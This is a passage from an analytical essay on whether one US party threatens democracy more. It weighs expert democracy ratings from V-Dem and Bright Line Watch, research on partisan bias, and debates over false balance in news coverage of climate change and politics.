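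He overstates the contrast a little. In 2018, Jennifer McCoy, Tahmina Rahman and Murat Somer, whose work he cites, analyzed Venezuela as a case of polarization alongside Hungary, Turkey and the United States. The Latin American cases also show that a left-wing party can meet his definition of radicalization in every respect except its exclusionary identity. When Correa got an assembly to force Ecuador's Congress into permanent recess, he captured an institution just as Viktor Orbán did when he took control of Hungary's courts. "Radicalization of the right" can therefore be accurate for some countries in some years, but scholars have to establish that in each case.

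Törnberg offers no new measurements, and he examines a radicalizing right in each of his four detailed cases (the United States, Brazil, Hungary and Germany). He also counts tougher immigration policies and law-and-order rhetoric among the "antipluralist positions" that European parties have adopted. Many conservatives want both less immigration and free elections, so he is mixing policy with democratic rules, much as users of NOMINATE do when they treat conservative voting as a sign of extremism in general.

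No one seems to have published a reply to his article yet. *Polarization and the Democratic System* proposes instead to keep the word but separate the different kinds of polarization and judge each on its own terms.

Expert surveys come closer to the test he leaves out, because experts answer the same questions about every party. Arioli (2025) explains in *Rising Anti-Pluralism in Hungary's Fidesz Party* that V-Party, a dataset covering parties around the world, has an anti-pluralism index that combines expert ratings of a party's commitment to the democratic process, demonization of opponents, encouragement of violence and disrespect for minority rights. In V-Party's first results, published in 2020, the Republican Party had moved sharply toward illiberalism by 2018, while the Democratic Party had changed little. These ratings are scholars' judgments, so the raters' own politics could affect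 them. The same is true of the country-level ratings behind the 24% fall in the US democracy score for 2025, reported in University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches Western democracies, with US decline unprecedented*.

### The case that both parties share the blame

Conservatives can point to many things Democrats have done in office. In 2013 Senate Democrats abolished the filibuster for most presidential nominations, and four years later Republicans did the same for the Supreme Court. In *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014) the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that President Barack Obama had wrongly bypassed the Senate to make three appointments. In August 2021 President Joe Biden said that most constitutional scholars doubted a new ban on evictions would survive in court. His administration imposed it anyway, and the Supreme Court blocked it within weeks.

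For many conservatives, the most serious example is the attempt to keep Trump off primary ballots in 2024. Democratic governors had appointed all seven justices of Colorado's supreme court, which ruled 4–3 that Trump could not appear on the state's primary ballot. Maine's Democratic secretary of state reached the same conclusion about her state's ballot. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the Colorado ruling in March 2024. To a Trump voter, the disqualifications looked like Democratic officials trying to choose the Republican candidate. Defenders of the decisions replied that they were enforcing the Constitution's ban on insurrectionists holding office.

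Conservatives can also object to the choice of norms. A scholar who counts filibusters and debt-ceiling threats, but not proposals to add justices to the Supreme Court or official pressure on social media companies to remove posts, will probably find that Republicans are worse. The list may be biased even if the scholar applies it equally to both parties.

Presidents of both parties have expanded their own power for decades and left precedents for their successors to use. George W. Bush authorized wiretaps without warrants. Obama continued military operations in Libya past the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit without approval from Congress. Trump declared an emergency in 2019 to pay for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund in full, and Biden used an emergency law to try to cancel about $430 billion in student debt.

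Both parties also gerrymander. Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump's America* (2025) recounts how Texas Republicans redrew their state's map in 2025 to gain five House seats, and how California Democrats developed a plan to offset the loss. Republicans acted first, and California's voters approved their state's new map in a referendum. But in both states, voters in districts drawn to produce a particular winner have lost some influence.

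Ordinary partisans are also more alike than their leaders. In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (2019), Peter Ditto and colleagues combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. In a typical experiment, participants judged nearly identical information that favored either their own side or the opposing side. Liberals and conservatives both rated the information more highly when it favored their own side. The bias was nearly the same size in both groups, with an average correlation of 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives.

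Jonathan Baron and John Jost objected in *False Equivalence* (2019) that the choice of studies favored a finding of symmetry. They also argued that the experiments might not measure bias at all, because someone with good reasons to think a policy works should be more skeptical of a study finding that it fails. Ditto and colleagues replied that they had chosen the studies least open to this explanation, and that these covered many of the central issues in American politics. Partisans may still differ in other ways, such as how often they encounter false claims, but the exchange gives little support to the idea that Republican voters are much more biased than Democratic voters when they judge the same kind of evidence.

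Tolerance of undemocratic conduct bears more directly on this question. *Democracy in America?* (2020), by Svolik and Matthew Graham, reports the experiment that found supporters of both parties lenient toward their own side. Its hypothetical candidates had randomly assigned parties, policies and positions on democratic rules. Some, for example, wanted to close polling stations in areas that supported the other party, or to ignore court rulings by judges from that party. Candidates who took such a position lost about 12% of their vote share on average. Voters with strong party loyalties punished them less.

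These candidates were invented, and real leaders can also persuade supporters that breaking a rule is necessary. But if Democratic and Republican voters are about equally forgiving, a difference in how often the parties break democratic rules more likely comes from their leaders. In that case, Democrats also can't assume their own voters would stop a Democratic president who behaved the same way.

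### Accepting defeat

The parties differ most clearly in how their leaders have responded to losing the presidency. In January 2005, 31 House Democrats and one Democratic senator voted to reject Ohio's electoral votes. John Kerry, who had already conceded to Bush, did not join them. In January 2021, 139 House Republicans and eight Republican senators voted to reject electoral votes from Arizona, Pennsylvania or both. That was about two thirds of House Republicans, compared with about 15% of House Democrats in 2005.

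The losing candidate's conduct matters even more. After losing the 2020 election, Trump refused to concede, asked Georgia's secretary of state to "find" enough votes to reverse his defeat there, and pressed Vice President Mike Pence to interfere with the count in Congress. His supporters then attacked the Capitol. In January 2025 Kamala Harris presided over the count that confirmed her defeat, and no Democrat objected. Two weeks later Trump returned to office and granted clemency to about 1,500 people charged over the attack.

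Important Republicans, including Pence and Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, refused to help Trump overturn his 2020 defeat. So the difference between the parties lies mainly in what Trump did and in how many Republican elected officials supported him. As of December 2026, no Democratic presidential candidate in modern times has made a comparable attempt to overturn a national defeat.

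These changes happened decades apart. Republican voting in Congress began moving right in the late 1970s, the obstruction that Mann and Ornstein described intensified after Obama took office in 2009, and the attempt to keep a defeated president in power came in 2020. Presidents of both parties stretched executive power throughout this period, although Carrier and Carothers's 2025 comparison suggests that Trump's second term has gone much further. Fifty years of roll-call votes are therefore weak evidence that Republicans threaten elections. The events of 2020 and 2021 are much stronger evidence, but they concern Trump and the officials who backed him, not everyone who votes Republican.

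## Can expert ratings show which leader is the danger?

A scholar who judges the parties by their leaders' acts still has to choose which acts to count. Expert ratings limit that choice. A research group asks many scholars the same questions over the years and publishes the average answers, so no single writer picks the evidence. Two such projects, V-Dem and Bright Line Watch, often come up in arguments about Donald Trump. In 2026 V-Dem reported the largest one-year fall in the history of American democracy, while Bright Line Watch reported a partial rebound.

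### How V-Dem turns opinions into a score

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, relies on expert coders, scholars who score a country's institutions on specific questions, mostly on a scale from 0 to 4. For example, they rate how likely the legislature would be to investigate the executive for breaking the law. Usually five or more coders answer each question for each country and year.

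Two coders can give different scores because they disagree about the facts or because one has a stricter standard. Suppose one gives Congress a 3 and the other gives it a 2. If the second coder also scores other countries lower than colleagues do, V-Dem's statistical model treats that coder as stricter and adjusts for it. To make such comparisons possible, V-Dem has some coders score several countries and many score the same invented cases. The model also gives less weight to coders whose answers are erratic and calculates a margin of error for each result.

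V-Dem then combines the results into a Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and has two parts. The electoral part (E) covers elections and also freedom of expression and association. The liberal part (L) covers civil liberties, equality before the law, and the limits that courts and the legislature place on the executive. According to V-Dem's codebook, the formula is:

Index = 0.25E + 0.25L + 0.5(E × L)

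Here E is V-Dem's electoral score raised to the power 1.585. Because of the last term, checks on power add more to the index in a country with good elections. If elections stay the same (E = 0.8) while L falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the index drops from 0.785 to 0.655, or about 17%.

The United States had a similar decline. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) put the American score for 2025 at 0.57, down 24% from the year before. The country fell from 20th to 51st of 179 and lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. The drop in its score was the largest in any one year of the American data, which go back to 1789. A decline of this size took Viktor Orbán more than four years in Hungary and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan about a decade in Turkey.

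Congress accounts for much of the decline. The score for legislative limits on the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61, its lowest level in over a century. The rating for congressional oversight fell from 3.2 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025, meaning coders now thought Congress was unlikely to question or investigate illegal acts by the executive. Freedom of expression fell from 0.94 to 0.73 over the same two years. The score for the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84.

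Nord and colleagues described the electoral side of American democracy as stable "for now", but that description reflects the 2024 vote, not 2025. Coders score elections only in years that have them, so the 2025 index reuses their judgment that the 2024 vote was free and fair. Reusing it also limited how far the index could fall. Coders will next judge American elections when they score 2026.

### Why Bright Line Watch reported a rebound

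Several times a year, Bright Line Watch asks political scientists at American universities to rate American democracy from 0 to 100 and publishes the average. Its *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) gives the averages since Trump's reelection.

| Survey | Average expert rating |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 67 |
| February 2025 | 55 |
| April 2025 | 53 |
| September 2025 | 54 |
| December 2025–January 2026 | 58 |
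| February–March 2026 | 57 |
| July 2026 | 60 |

By July 2026 the experts' rating had regained half of the 14 points it had lost. It was still below the lowest rating under Joe Biden (66) and about level with the lowest of Trump's first term (61). It was close to the experts' recent ratings of Poland and Mexico, and more than 20 points below Britain's.

This does not contradict V-Dem. Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026) notes that Bright Line Watch's ratings show the same sharp decline, nearly all of it in the first months of 2025. V-Dem publishes one score a year, so a sudden drop in February followed by ten flat months looks the same in its data as a steady decline. A reader who sees only the V-Dem figure may assume that the decline was still going on when V-Dem's report came out in March 2026, and one who sees only the word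 "rebound" may not realize how low the ratings were when it began.

The two projects' ratings can also reflect different events. Republicans lost badly in the off-year elections of November 2025, and Bright Line Watch thought this might explain the higher ratings that followed, because the losses showed that the opposition could still win. V-Dem's election scores could not reflect those results until the following year.

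Averages also hide serious disagreement among the experts. In July 2026, 55% said the United States had free and fair elections with moderate checks on power, while 41% said it had unfair elections with weak checks. A writer who reports simply that "experts" think American elections are fair, or that they think they are unfair, leaves out a large share of those surveyed.

Bright Line Watch (2026) surveyed another 492 political scientists between October 3 and 17, shortly before the midterms. It again described an unprecedented decline followed by a partial rebound. It also warned that the prospect of Republican losses had raised fears that the federal government would interfere in the vote or that Trump would again claim an election was stolen.

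The midterms went better than many had feared. Langfitt (2026) reports in *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms* that political scientists counted democracy among the winners. In *What the midterm showed about American democracy* (Sides and Lee, 2026), the political scientist Frances Lee revisited her September prediction of a normal midterm and now thought that this optimism had been "too cautious". Turnout was the second highest for a midterm in more than a century, and gerrymandering did not save the party in power.

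Brechenmacher (2026), in *The Midterm Results Are Not a Clean Bill of Health*, accepts that voters can still hold a government to account but argues that repair is still needed. That fits the V-Dem figures, because the coders had lowered the country's rating for a passive Congress and pressure on the press. A fair election can change who runs Congress, but it does not by itself fix either problem.

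### Have the experts become gloomier?

All these numbers depend on scholars keeping the same standard from year to year. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned whether scholars do. Most evidence for a worldwide decline in democracy came from expert judgments, so Little and Meng collected indicators that require less judgment, such as how often incumbents lose elections, whether leaders evade term limits, and how many journalists governments jail. Together, these indicators showed little sign of a global decline over the previous decade.

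One possible explanation is that coders had become more pessimistic. News about dying democracies might lead a scholar to give a 2 for conduct that would have earned a 3 ten years earlier. V-Dem's model can correct for one coder who is stricter than the rest, but it has much less information to correct with if all of them become stricter together. Little and Meng did not claim to have proved this. They accepted that democracy might be eroding almost entirely in ways that only human judgment can detect, but said the existing evidence did not establish that it was.

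V-Dem researchers led by Carl Henrik Knutsen replied that the supposedly objective indicators cover too little of what democracy means. In Poland, for example, V-Dem's coders recorded a decline after the Law and Justice party took power in 2015 and a recovery after it lost the 2023 election. A count of incumbent defeats correctly includes 2023 as a sign of health, but it doesn't measure what happened to the courts and public media in the eight years before. But the defeat also shows that electoral competition had survived, which a reader who knew only the falling scores might not have expected.

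In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (2024), Olivier Bergeron-Boutin, John Carey, Gretchen Helmke and Eli Rau used 19 rounds of Bright Line Watch surveys to test whether immersion in the subject makes scholars gloomy. If it does, the most immersed experts should give the lowest ratings. But experts who had answered the survey most often, those who were vocal about American democracy on Twitter, and those who had also coded for V-Dem were no more pessimistic than the other participants.

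This is reassuring about the most outspoken experts, whom a critic would suspect first. But Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues conceded that they could not test Little and Meng's hypothesis directly. Because they compared experts with one another, they would have found the same result if the whole profession had become more pessimistic at the same rate. Two of the colleagues, Carey and Helmke, also help run Bright Line Watch and have a stake in its credibility.

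Neither paper covers Trump's second term, and Little and Meng's argument is about the global average. A gradual change in coders' standards could look like a slow global decline, but it could not easily produce a fall of 0.18 in one country in one year. A sudden change in mood could, if coders were dismayed by the 2024 election and lowered every score. But we would then expect all the scores to fall by similar amounts, and the score for Congress fell about four times as far as the score for the courts.

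Answers to Bright Line Watch's detailed questions also suggest that the experts were not determined to think the worst. Between September 2025 and early 2026, their ratings changed significantly on only two of 35 democratic principles, and both improved. The share who thought the courts effectively limited the president rose from 18% to 32%, around the time the Supreme Court ruled against Trump's tariffs. The share who thought officeholders were not using the military for political ends rose from 20% to 45% after the National Guard left several cities.

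The experts' overall ratings are less steady. In the survey from December 2025 to January 2026, they averaged 60 before American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and 56 afterward. Liberty Nation's *Experts say democracy is eroding but their bias is showing*, a conservative commentary, compares such judgments to an Etch A Sketch drawing. The complaint has some merit here. The U.S. president had acted without congressional approval, which is a fair reason to lower a score, but the same experts considered the raid a less serious threat to democracy than many other recent events. A change of three or four points between surveys may therefore reflect the week's news, but the 14-point fall in early 2025 was too large and lasted too long to be explained that way.

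### Why do experts side with Democrats?

Experts, Republicans and Democrats use the rating scale differently, so their scores for American democracy can't be compared directly. In July 2026 the experts' average was 60, almost the same as the Republican average of 59, while the Democratic average was only 50. Bright Line Watch also asked each group to rate an invented country with fair elections, independent courts and a free press, and the answers show what each group means by a high score.

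| Group, winter 2025–26 | United States | Invented strong democracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 57 | 93 | 36 |
| Democrats | 45 | 79 | 34 |
| Republicans | 64 | 68 | 4 |

Experts and Democrats thought the country fell short of a strong democracy by almost the same amount, while Republicans saw hardly any shortfall. Experts' ratings also move in the same direction as Democrats'. After Trump's reelection, both groups lowered their ratings and Republicans raised theirs. Between early 2026 and July, ratings rose by three points among experts and five among Democrats, and fell by five among Republicans.

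Conservatives can object that the experts are Democrats, and most of them probably are. In 2018, Mitchell Langbert checked voter registrations at leading liberal arts colleges and found about eight Democrats for every Republican among political scientists. Conservatives can also point out that expert ratings never went below 66 while Biden was president, even though officials in Colorado and Maine tried to keep Trump off the ballot in 2023 and 2024. Someone who regards those disqualifications as a grave attack on democracy will wonder whether the experts hold Democrats to the same standard.

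Experts and Democrats may instead have been reacting to real events that Republicans had a motive to excuse. But Democrats' agreement adds very little to the experts' case, because Democrats would probably have lowered their ratings after losing to any Republican. Bright Line Watch has found since 2017 that supporters of each party rate democracy more highly when their own party holds the White House, which explains both the rise in Republican ratings in 2025 and the fall in Democratic ones.

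Choosing between the two readings requires other evidence, and some of it favors the experts. They presumably disliked Trump in his first term too, but their rating never dropped below 60 during those four years, so dislike alone doesn't explain why it fell to 53 within three months of his return. Experts also disagree with Democrats on some questions. In Bright Line Watch's July survey, 81% of experts said that the country does not bar parties for their ideology, compared with 50% of Republicans and 33% of Democrats. Experts were also about twice as likely as either party's supporters to say elections are free from foreign influence.

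In an early 2026 survey described in Bright Line Watch's *Our Work*, federal judges, lawyers and law professors also reported significant erosion of the rule of law since Trump's return, including politicized law enforcement. This is a useful second opinion from people with different expertise, but it doesn't answer the charge of partisanship, because lawyers and law professors may also lean left. Publishing the ratings of conservative and liberal experts separately would answer it better. If conservatives' ratings also fell steeply in 2025, the charge would be much weaker.

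Until then, it seems reasonable to trust the direction of the ratings more than their exact size. Partisan feeling may explain some of the fall, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, since the experts distinguished between Congress and the courts and gave credit when things improved.

### From a country's score to a leader's name

A writer can use these ratings to say that most experts think American democracy weakened sharply in the first months of Trump's second term and had partly recovered by July 2026. That statement is already candid because it identifies the government and the date.

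The experts rate a country's institutions, so a lower score does not show that Trump alone was responsible. Much of the fall in V-Dem's score reflects what Congress failed to do, and Nord and colleagues describe its Republican majority as having apparently abdicated its role. Experts surveyed by Bright Line Watch also blamed the Supreme Court. At least three in four considered *Trump v. Slaughter*, which ended protections for the heads of independent agencies, a threat to democracy. A writer has to name the acts behind a lower score to connect it with a person.

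The ratings also cannot compare Trump with an opponent who is out of office. A party without the White House has no executive conduct to rate, and nobody has scored a hypothetical Harris presidency. The closest substitute is a forecast from July 2026, when the experts expected American democracy to score 72 in 2032 if a Democrat wins the 2028 election, 67 if a Republican without Trump's endorsement wins, and 49 if a Republican with his endorsement wins. The 18-point gap between the two kinds of Republican is much larger than the 5-point gap between a Democrat and a Republican without Trump's endorsement, so the forecast does not support a warning about Republicans in general.

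Those are predictions, though, and the same experts have a poor forecasting record. Bright Line Watch now adjusts their forecasts for what it calls "excess pessimism". In Dartmouth's *U.S. Democracy Rankings Remain Stable But With a Red Flag* (2025), Bright Line Watch co-director Brendan Nyhan said in October that there was no evidence of the ratings rebounding, but they rose in the next survey. Forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus had expected a rating of 50 by the end of 2025, and an AI forecaster had expected 52. The experts gave 60 just before the Maduro raid. If the experts are equally pessimistic about every future president, the gap between the candidates is unaffected, but if they are most pessimistic about Trump's allies, the gap is too wide.

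A forecast of AI misuse is even further from what the experts have rated. None of Bright Line Watch's 35 principles mentions AI, and an expert on courts and elections may know nothing about who controls a military's software. The ratings can still help assess one safeguard. A leader who wanted to use AI against opponents would find it easier if Congress did not investigate, and V-Dem's coders thought that Congress had become much less likely to do so in 2025. The research group choosing between two drafts could cite that as evidence that the safeguard is weak. It would include the year, because the members elected in November 2026 take their seats in January.

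## When does balanced coverage mislead?

A reporter who covers V-Dem's finding about Congress will normally also quote someone who rejects it, and must decide how much space to give them. Journalists had this argument about climate change long before they had it about Donald Trump, and much of the experimental evidence on balanced coverage comes from science reporting.

### Climate change and the two-sided story

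In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) sampled 636 news stories on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 stories that discussed its cause, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural variation could explain all of it. Another 35% presented both views but stressed the human contribution, which came closest to what scientists thought. About 6% left the skeptics out, and another 6% mainly cast doubt on the human role.

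In 1988 and 1989 most newspaper stories stressed the human contribution to climate change, and the even split became common only from 1990. By then politicians had begun to fight over the subject, government officials had overtaken scientists as the most cited sources, and a small group of skeptics had become prominent. Scientists had not become less sure. In a draft plan leaked in 1998, oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups proposed spending $600,000 on media relations and judging its success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

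Another reason was that most reporters lacked the time or training to check a scientific claim, so they quoted one person from each side instead.

Boykoff and Boykoff's argument is weaker on coverage of what governments should do. They found that 78% of 367 stories gave even treatment to options ranging from voluntary to mandatory. They called this biased as well, because they thought scientists agreed that mandatory action was needed immediately. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepted that newspapers had misreported the science but objected to confusing scientific findings with judgments about what people ought to do. That objection seems right, because climatologists can estimate how much warming a ton of carbon dioxide causes, but whether to tax it also depends on what the tax costs and who pays.

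Evenly split coverage has since become much rarer. Lucy McAllister and colleagues reported in 2021 that about 90% of the stories they sampled from newspapers in five countries, published between 2005 and 2019, described the human role in climate change accurately.

### What readers conclude from two opposing views

Boykoff and Boykoff measured only what newspapers printed. Imundo and Rapp (2021), in *When Fairness Is Flawed*, tested how balanced coverage affects readers in three experiments. Participants saw a contrarian view, such as the claim that climate change is not a problem, either alone or paired with a climate scientist's view. Either way, they then thought experts agreed less about climate change. It didn't matter whether the contrarian had any expertise.

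After reading the contrarian argument, participants who also read a plain statement of where most experts stood showed no drop in perceived consensus, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the experts'. Adding a scientist did not undo the damage. In Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021), the two psychologists suggest that reporters could use these statements and still let fringe voices be heard.

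Readers may misjudge how much experts agree even when they are given the numbers. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) told every participant how many experts on a panel took each side. Some participants also read comments from one expert on each side, and they perceived less agreement among the experts than the others did. Perhaps two vivid quotations are easier to remember than a tally, and a sentence that interprets the tally helps more than the tally itself.

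Warning readers in advance can also work. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* reports an experiment in which falsely balanced articles lowered readers' estimates of the scientific consensus, but not if readers had first received an explanation of how such articles mislead. The paper also cites research by Aaron McCright and colleagues in which climate misinformation affected mainly conservatives and had no effect on liberals. A remedy that works on average might therefore work badly for the readers who most need it, which is a reason for caution in politics, where nearly every reader already favors a side.

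Readers can reasonably draw the wrong conclusion from a story with one expert on each side. Someone who can't judge a climate model can still notice whether climate scientists disagree, and such a story suggests that they do.

Balanced coverage can mislead even when every quotation in it is accurate. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) makes this point with a mathematical model of how evidence spreads. If 80 of 100 sound studies find that a chemical is harmful and a journalist accurately reports ten from each side, readers see an even split when the real one is four to one.

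### How the argument moved to politics

Some critics of two-sided climate stories thought the same format was right for politics. Boykoff and Boykoff quote the journalist Ross Gelbspan, who wrote that on political and social issues, presenting both sides' best arguments with equal weight is "a fundamental check on biased reporting". He thought the format caused problems only when reporters applied it to science.

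Jay Rosen, a journalism professor at New York University, thought balanced coverage caused problems in politics too. In 2009 he criticized "he said, she said" stories, in which reporters set two competing claims side by side without checking them, even though they could. The next year he called the attitude behind these stories "the view from nowhere", a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Reporters with this attitude ask for trust because they appear to have no views, and often place themselves halfway between the parties to prove it. Rosen wanted them to explain their own perspective and show their evidence. Another weakness of the halfway point is that it moves whenever one party moves, even if the facts stay the same.

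During the 2019 British election campaign, Boris Johnson's Conservatives said they were building 40 new hospitals. The BBC's own fact-checkers concluded online that the government was not doing this. Ceri Hughes and colleagues found in 2023 that the BBC's main evening television news had instead balanced Johnson's claim against a rebuttal by the Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn, so viewers heard two politicians disagree about a question the BBC had by then settled.

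The argument became much angrier in the United States in 2016. Thomas Patterson of Harvard found that coverage of Hillary Clinton's and Donald Trump's fitness for office during the general election campaign was 87% negative for each candidate. Critics took the matching figures as evidence that reporters had treated Clinton's use of a private email server as comparable to everything they had learned about Trump.

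Liz Spayd, then the New York Times's public editor, who handled readers' complaints, defended the paper that September. She accepted that journalists should not present two claims as equally credible when the facts favor one. But she suspected critics really wanted reporters to apply their own moral and ideological judgments to the candidates. If reporters decided the emails were a small matter compared with Trump's invitation to Russia to hack his opponent, she asked, would they next stop covering the emails to avoid confusing the public? She also noted that people mostly made the complaint on behalf of liberal causes and candidates.

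Pippenger, in *Confusion About False Balance at the Paper of Record*, answered that Spayd had merged two complaints. One was that heavy coverage of the Clinton Foundation suggested wrongdoing as serious as what reporters had found at Trump's charity. The other was that the Times should avoid damaging stories about Clinton because Trump was dangerous. Pippenger thought the first would be a real failing, and that the second would also be wrong if anyone were doing it. He added that the critics' politics did not make them mistaken. Talking Points Memo's *The Crisis at The Times And That Public Editor Piece* conceded that Spayd had identified real weaknesses in clumsy versions of the criticism, but argued that balance as journalists practice it is inevitably in tension with accuracy.

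Pippenger is right about the two complaints, but Spayd's worry is reasonable for part of the first one. Reporters can check whether Trump's charity broke the law, but they can't decide from facts alone how many front-page stories the charity deserves compared with an FBI investigation of the other candidate, because that requires a judgment about importance.

### Sulzberger's defense, and the fight over CBS

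By 2018 some readers were making the second complaint. In *Journalism's Essential Value* (2023), A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of the Times, describes the paper's report that Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, had suggested secretly recording Trump. Many people on the left were furious, less because they thought the report was untrue than because Trump might use it to justify firing Rosenstein and ending the investigation into Russian interference. Sulzberger thought they were asking the paper to hide important news from the public.

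He calls his ideal independence, by which he means a commitment to following the facts wherever they lead. It requires reporters to state facts plainly "even if they appear to favor one side of a dispute", and to convey uncertainty when the facts are unclear or open to reasonable dispute, which he says is more often the case. This standard applies equally to every side, so in principle he agrees with the critics of false balance. News Literacy Matters reports that he admitted news outlets, including his own, had not been plainspoken enough about Trump's falsehoods.

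They disagree more about how the Times applies the principle. Margaret Sullivan wrote about false balance as the paper's new public editor in 2012, and later accused the paper of it. In *An ugly case of 'false balance' in the New York Times*, she criticized a 2024 story whose headline said that Harris and Trump both had housing ideas and economists had doubts. The headline was accurate, since economists did doubt parts of both plans, but it gave no hint that Trump's included deporting millions of people.

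Conservatives also criticize Sulzberger's account. The American Conservative's *Still Manufacturing Consent* argues that journalism should be judged by its truthfulness, not its virtue, and prefers Walter Lippmann's 1919 critique of the press.

Sulzberger, a leading defender of impartial reporting, does not think it prevents him from criticizing Trump by name, though he insists that the Times is not Trump's opponent. In a 2025 speech at the University of Notre Dame, he said the free press was "under direct attack" and blamed Trump's rhetoric, but he also praised Trump for making himself available to reporters, according to TheWrap's *NYT Publisher Blasts Trump for Anti-Media Rhetoric*. In an essay adapted from the speech, he wrote that "We're not the resistance" and that his job was to cover political debates, not join them, as quoted in Fox News' *President Trump opens up about historic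 accomplishments*.

The sharpest recent dispute concerns CBS News, whose new owner, David Ellison, made Bari Weiss editor in chief in October 2025. Weiss, a former Times columnist, promised staff that CBS would hold both parties to "equal scrutiny". People have read this both as applying the same standard to each party and as reaching the same result for each. That December she postponed a *60 Minutes* report about Venezuelans whom the administration had sent to a prison in El Salvador, saying that it needed more reporting, including more from the administration. The report's correspondent, Sharyn Alfonsi, replied that officials had declined to comment. If refusing to comment could stop a story, she wrote, the government would have a "kill switch" over reporting it disliked. CBS broadcast the report in January 2026.

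Weiss had a case for seeking the officials' side, as any fair reporter should. But a rule that a story can't run until both sides have spoken would favor the side with more to hide.

In May 2026 Sulzberger accused CBS of changing its journalism to "align" with Trump (Mediaite, *NY Times Publisher Thrashes 'Altered' CBS News's Move to 'Align' With Trump*). He said the network's owners were "dispensing with even the pretense of journalistic norms" (The Daily Beast, *New York Times Owner Savages CBS for Going MAGA*). Weiss's supporters think that network news had leaned left for years and that she is correcting it. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) notes that an accusation of bias, whether true or not, can itself distort coverage by pushing reporters to overcorrect.

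The media critic Dan Kennedy criticized Sulzberger's paper more mildly. In *The Times may not be perfect, but it remains staunchly independent* (2026), he praised the Times for keeping its independence while others gave in, but thought it could be more skeptical of power.

### Three conditions for calling balance false

A definite test makes these disputes easier to sort out. Balance is false when, and only when, one standard applies to both sides, the evidence under that standard is clearly unequal, and the presentation implies that the sides are about equal.

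Political claims can meet all three. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* gives the example of a passage about Barack Obama's birthplace. Its writer concludes that Obama was born in Hawaii but says it is fine for others to keep questioning it. Obama's birthplace is a factual matter even though he was a politician, and Hawaii's officials had confirmed the record.

Claims about threats to democracy vary more. A story could truthfully say that politicians in both parties have refused to accept defeat. Stacey Abrams, the Democrat who lost Georgia's 2018 election for governor, said she would not concede, although she acknowledged that the state would certify her opponent as the winner. Trump did not concede in 2020. If the standard is whether the loser conceded, the two are alike.

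But democracy depends much more on whether losers try to change the result than on whether they give a gracious speech. Abrams's allies sued over how Georgia ran its elections, and her opponent took office on time. Trump and his allies lost about 60 lawsuits, some before judges he had appointed, and he still tried to have the result reversed. Reporters can use court records, recorded calls and sworn testimony to check whether each politician tried to change the result. The evidence is clearly unequal, so a story that mentions only that both refused to concede creates false balance.

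Gerrymandering is different because both parties do it. A story that gives about equal space to the new 2025 maps in Texas and California is probably fair, as long as it says which state acted first.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon does not meet the second condition either, since the courts have split over it. A reporter who gives both sides a full hearing is describing an open legal question.

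Coverage of opinion polls can also mislead. In October 2022, an NBC News poll found that about 80% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans thought the other party posed a threat that would destroy America if not stopped. A headline saying that most Democrats and most Republicans see the other party as a threat would be accurate. The story would create false balance only if it let readers take the matching percentages as evidence that the parties had behaved alike.

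The broadest claim, that one party is the greater danger to democracy overall, is the hardest to test. It covers how each party responds to losing elections, treats the courts and the press, uses executive orders, and much else, and people who agree on every fact can still weigh them differently. A reporter can say that Trump's attempt to stay in office in 2021 has no modern Democratic equivalent. To reach an overall verdict, the reporter also has to say how much that attempt matters relative to everything else. Coverage can fairly include people who weigh the facts differently, but it would be false balance to give space to someone who denies that the attempt happened.

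### Who decides what counts as false?

The main objection to this argument is that politics has nothing like the scientific consensus on climate change. Researchers don't run controlled experiments on constitutions. The scholars closest to an expert panel mostly favor one party, and so do the journalists who would report their views. In a 2022 survey by Syracuse University, 36% of American journalists called themselves Democrats, 3% Republicans, and about half independents. A Republican who hears that reporters have stopped balancing the two parties may reasonably think that the reporters are judging their own political opponents.

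Experts can also make mistakes that help their own side. In October 2020, more than 50 former intelligence officials wrote that the release of emails said to be from Hunter Biden's laptop looked like a Russian operation, though they admitted they had no evidence of Russian involvement. Many newsrooms treated the story with suspicion. In 2022, the New York Times and the Washington Post reported that some of the emails were genuine. Reporters who had treated the officials' letter as a consensus and the other side as a fringe had abandoned balanced coverage too soon.

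David Rapp's comparisons vary in strength. In Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change* (2022), he says that if 99 doctors thought you needed surgery and one disagreed, you would probably listen to the 99. He also cites masks against COVID-19 as an example of false balance, but a 2023 review of randomized trials could not establish how well promoting masks slowed the spread of respiratory viruses. Most doctors may favor something before the evidence for it is strong, and a story that reported only their agreement would not tell readers how strong the evidence is.

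Many political acts can be checked without expert opinion. Officials certify results, courts publish rulings, and legislatures record votes. It is no harder to establish whether a defeated candidate accepted a certified result than whether a company paid its taxes. Motives, forecasts and overall verdicts can't be checked this way, but much of what people argue about can be.

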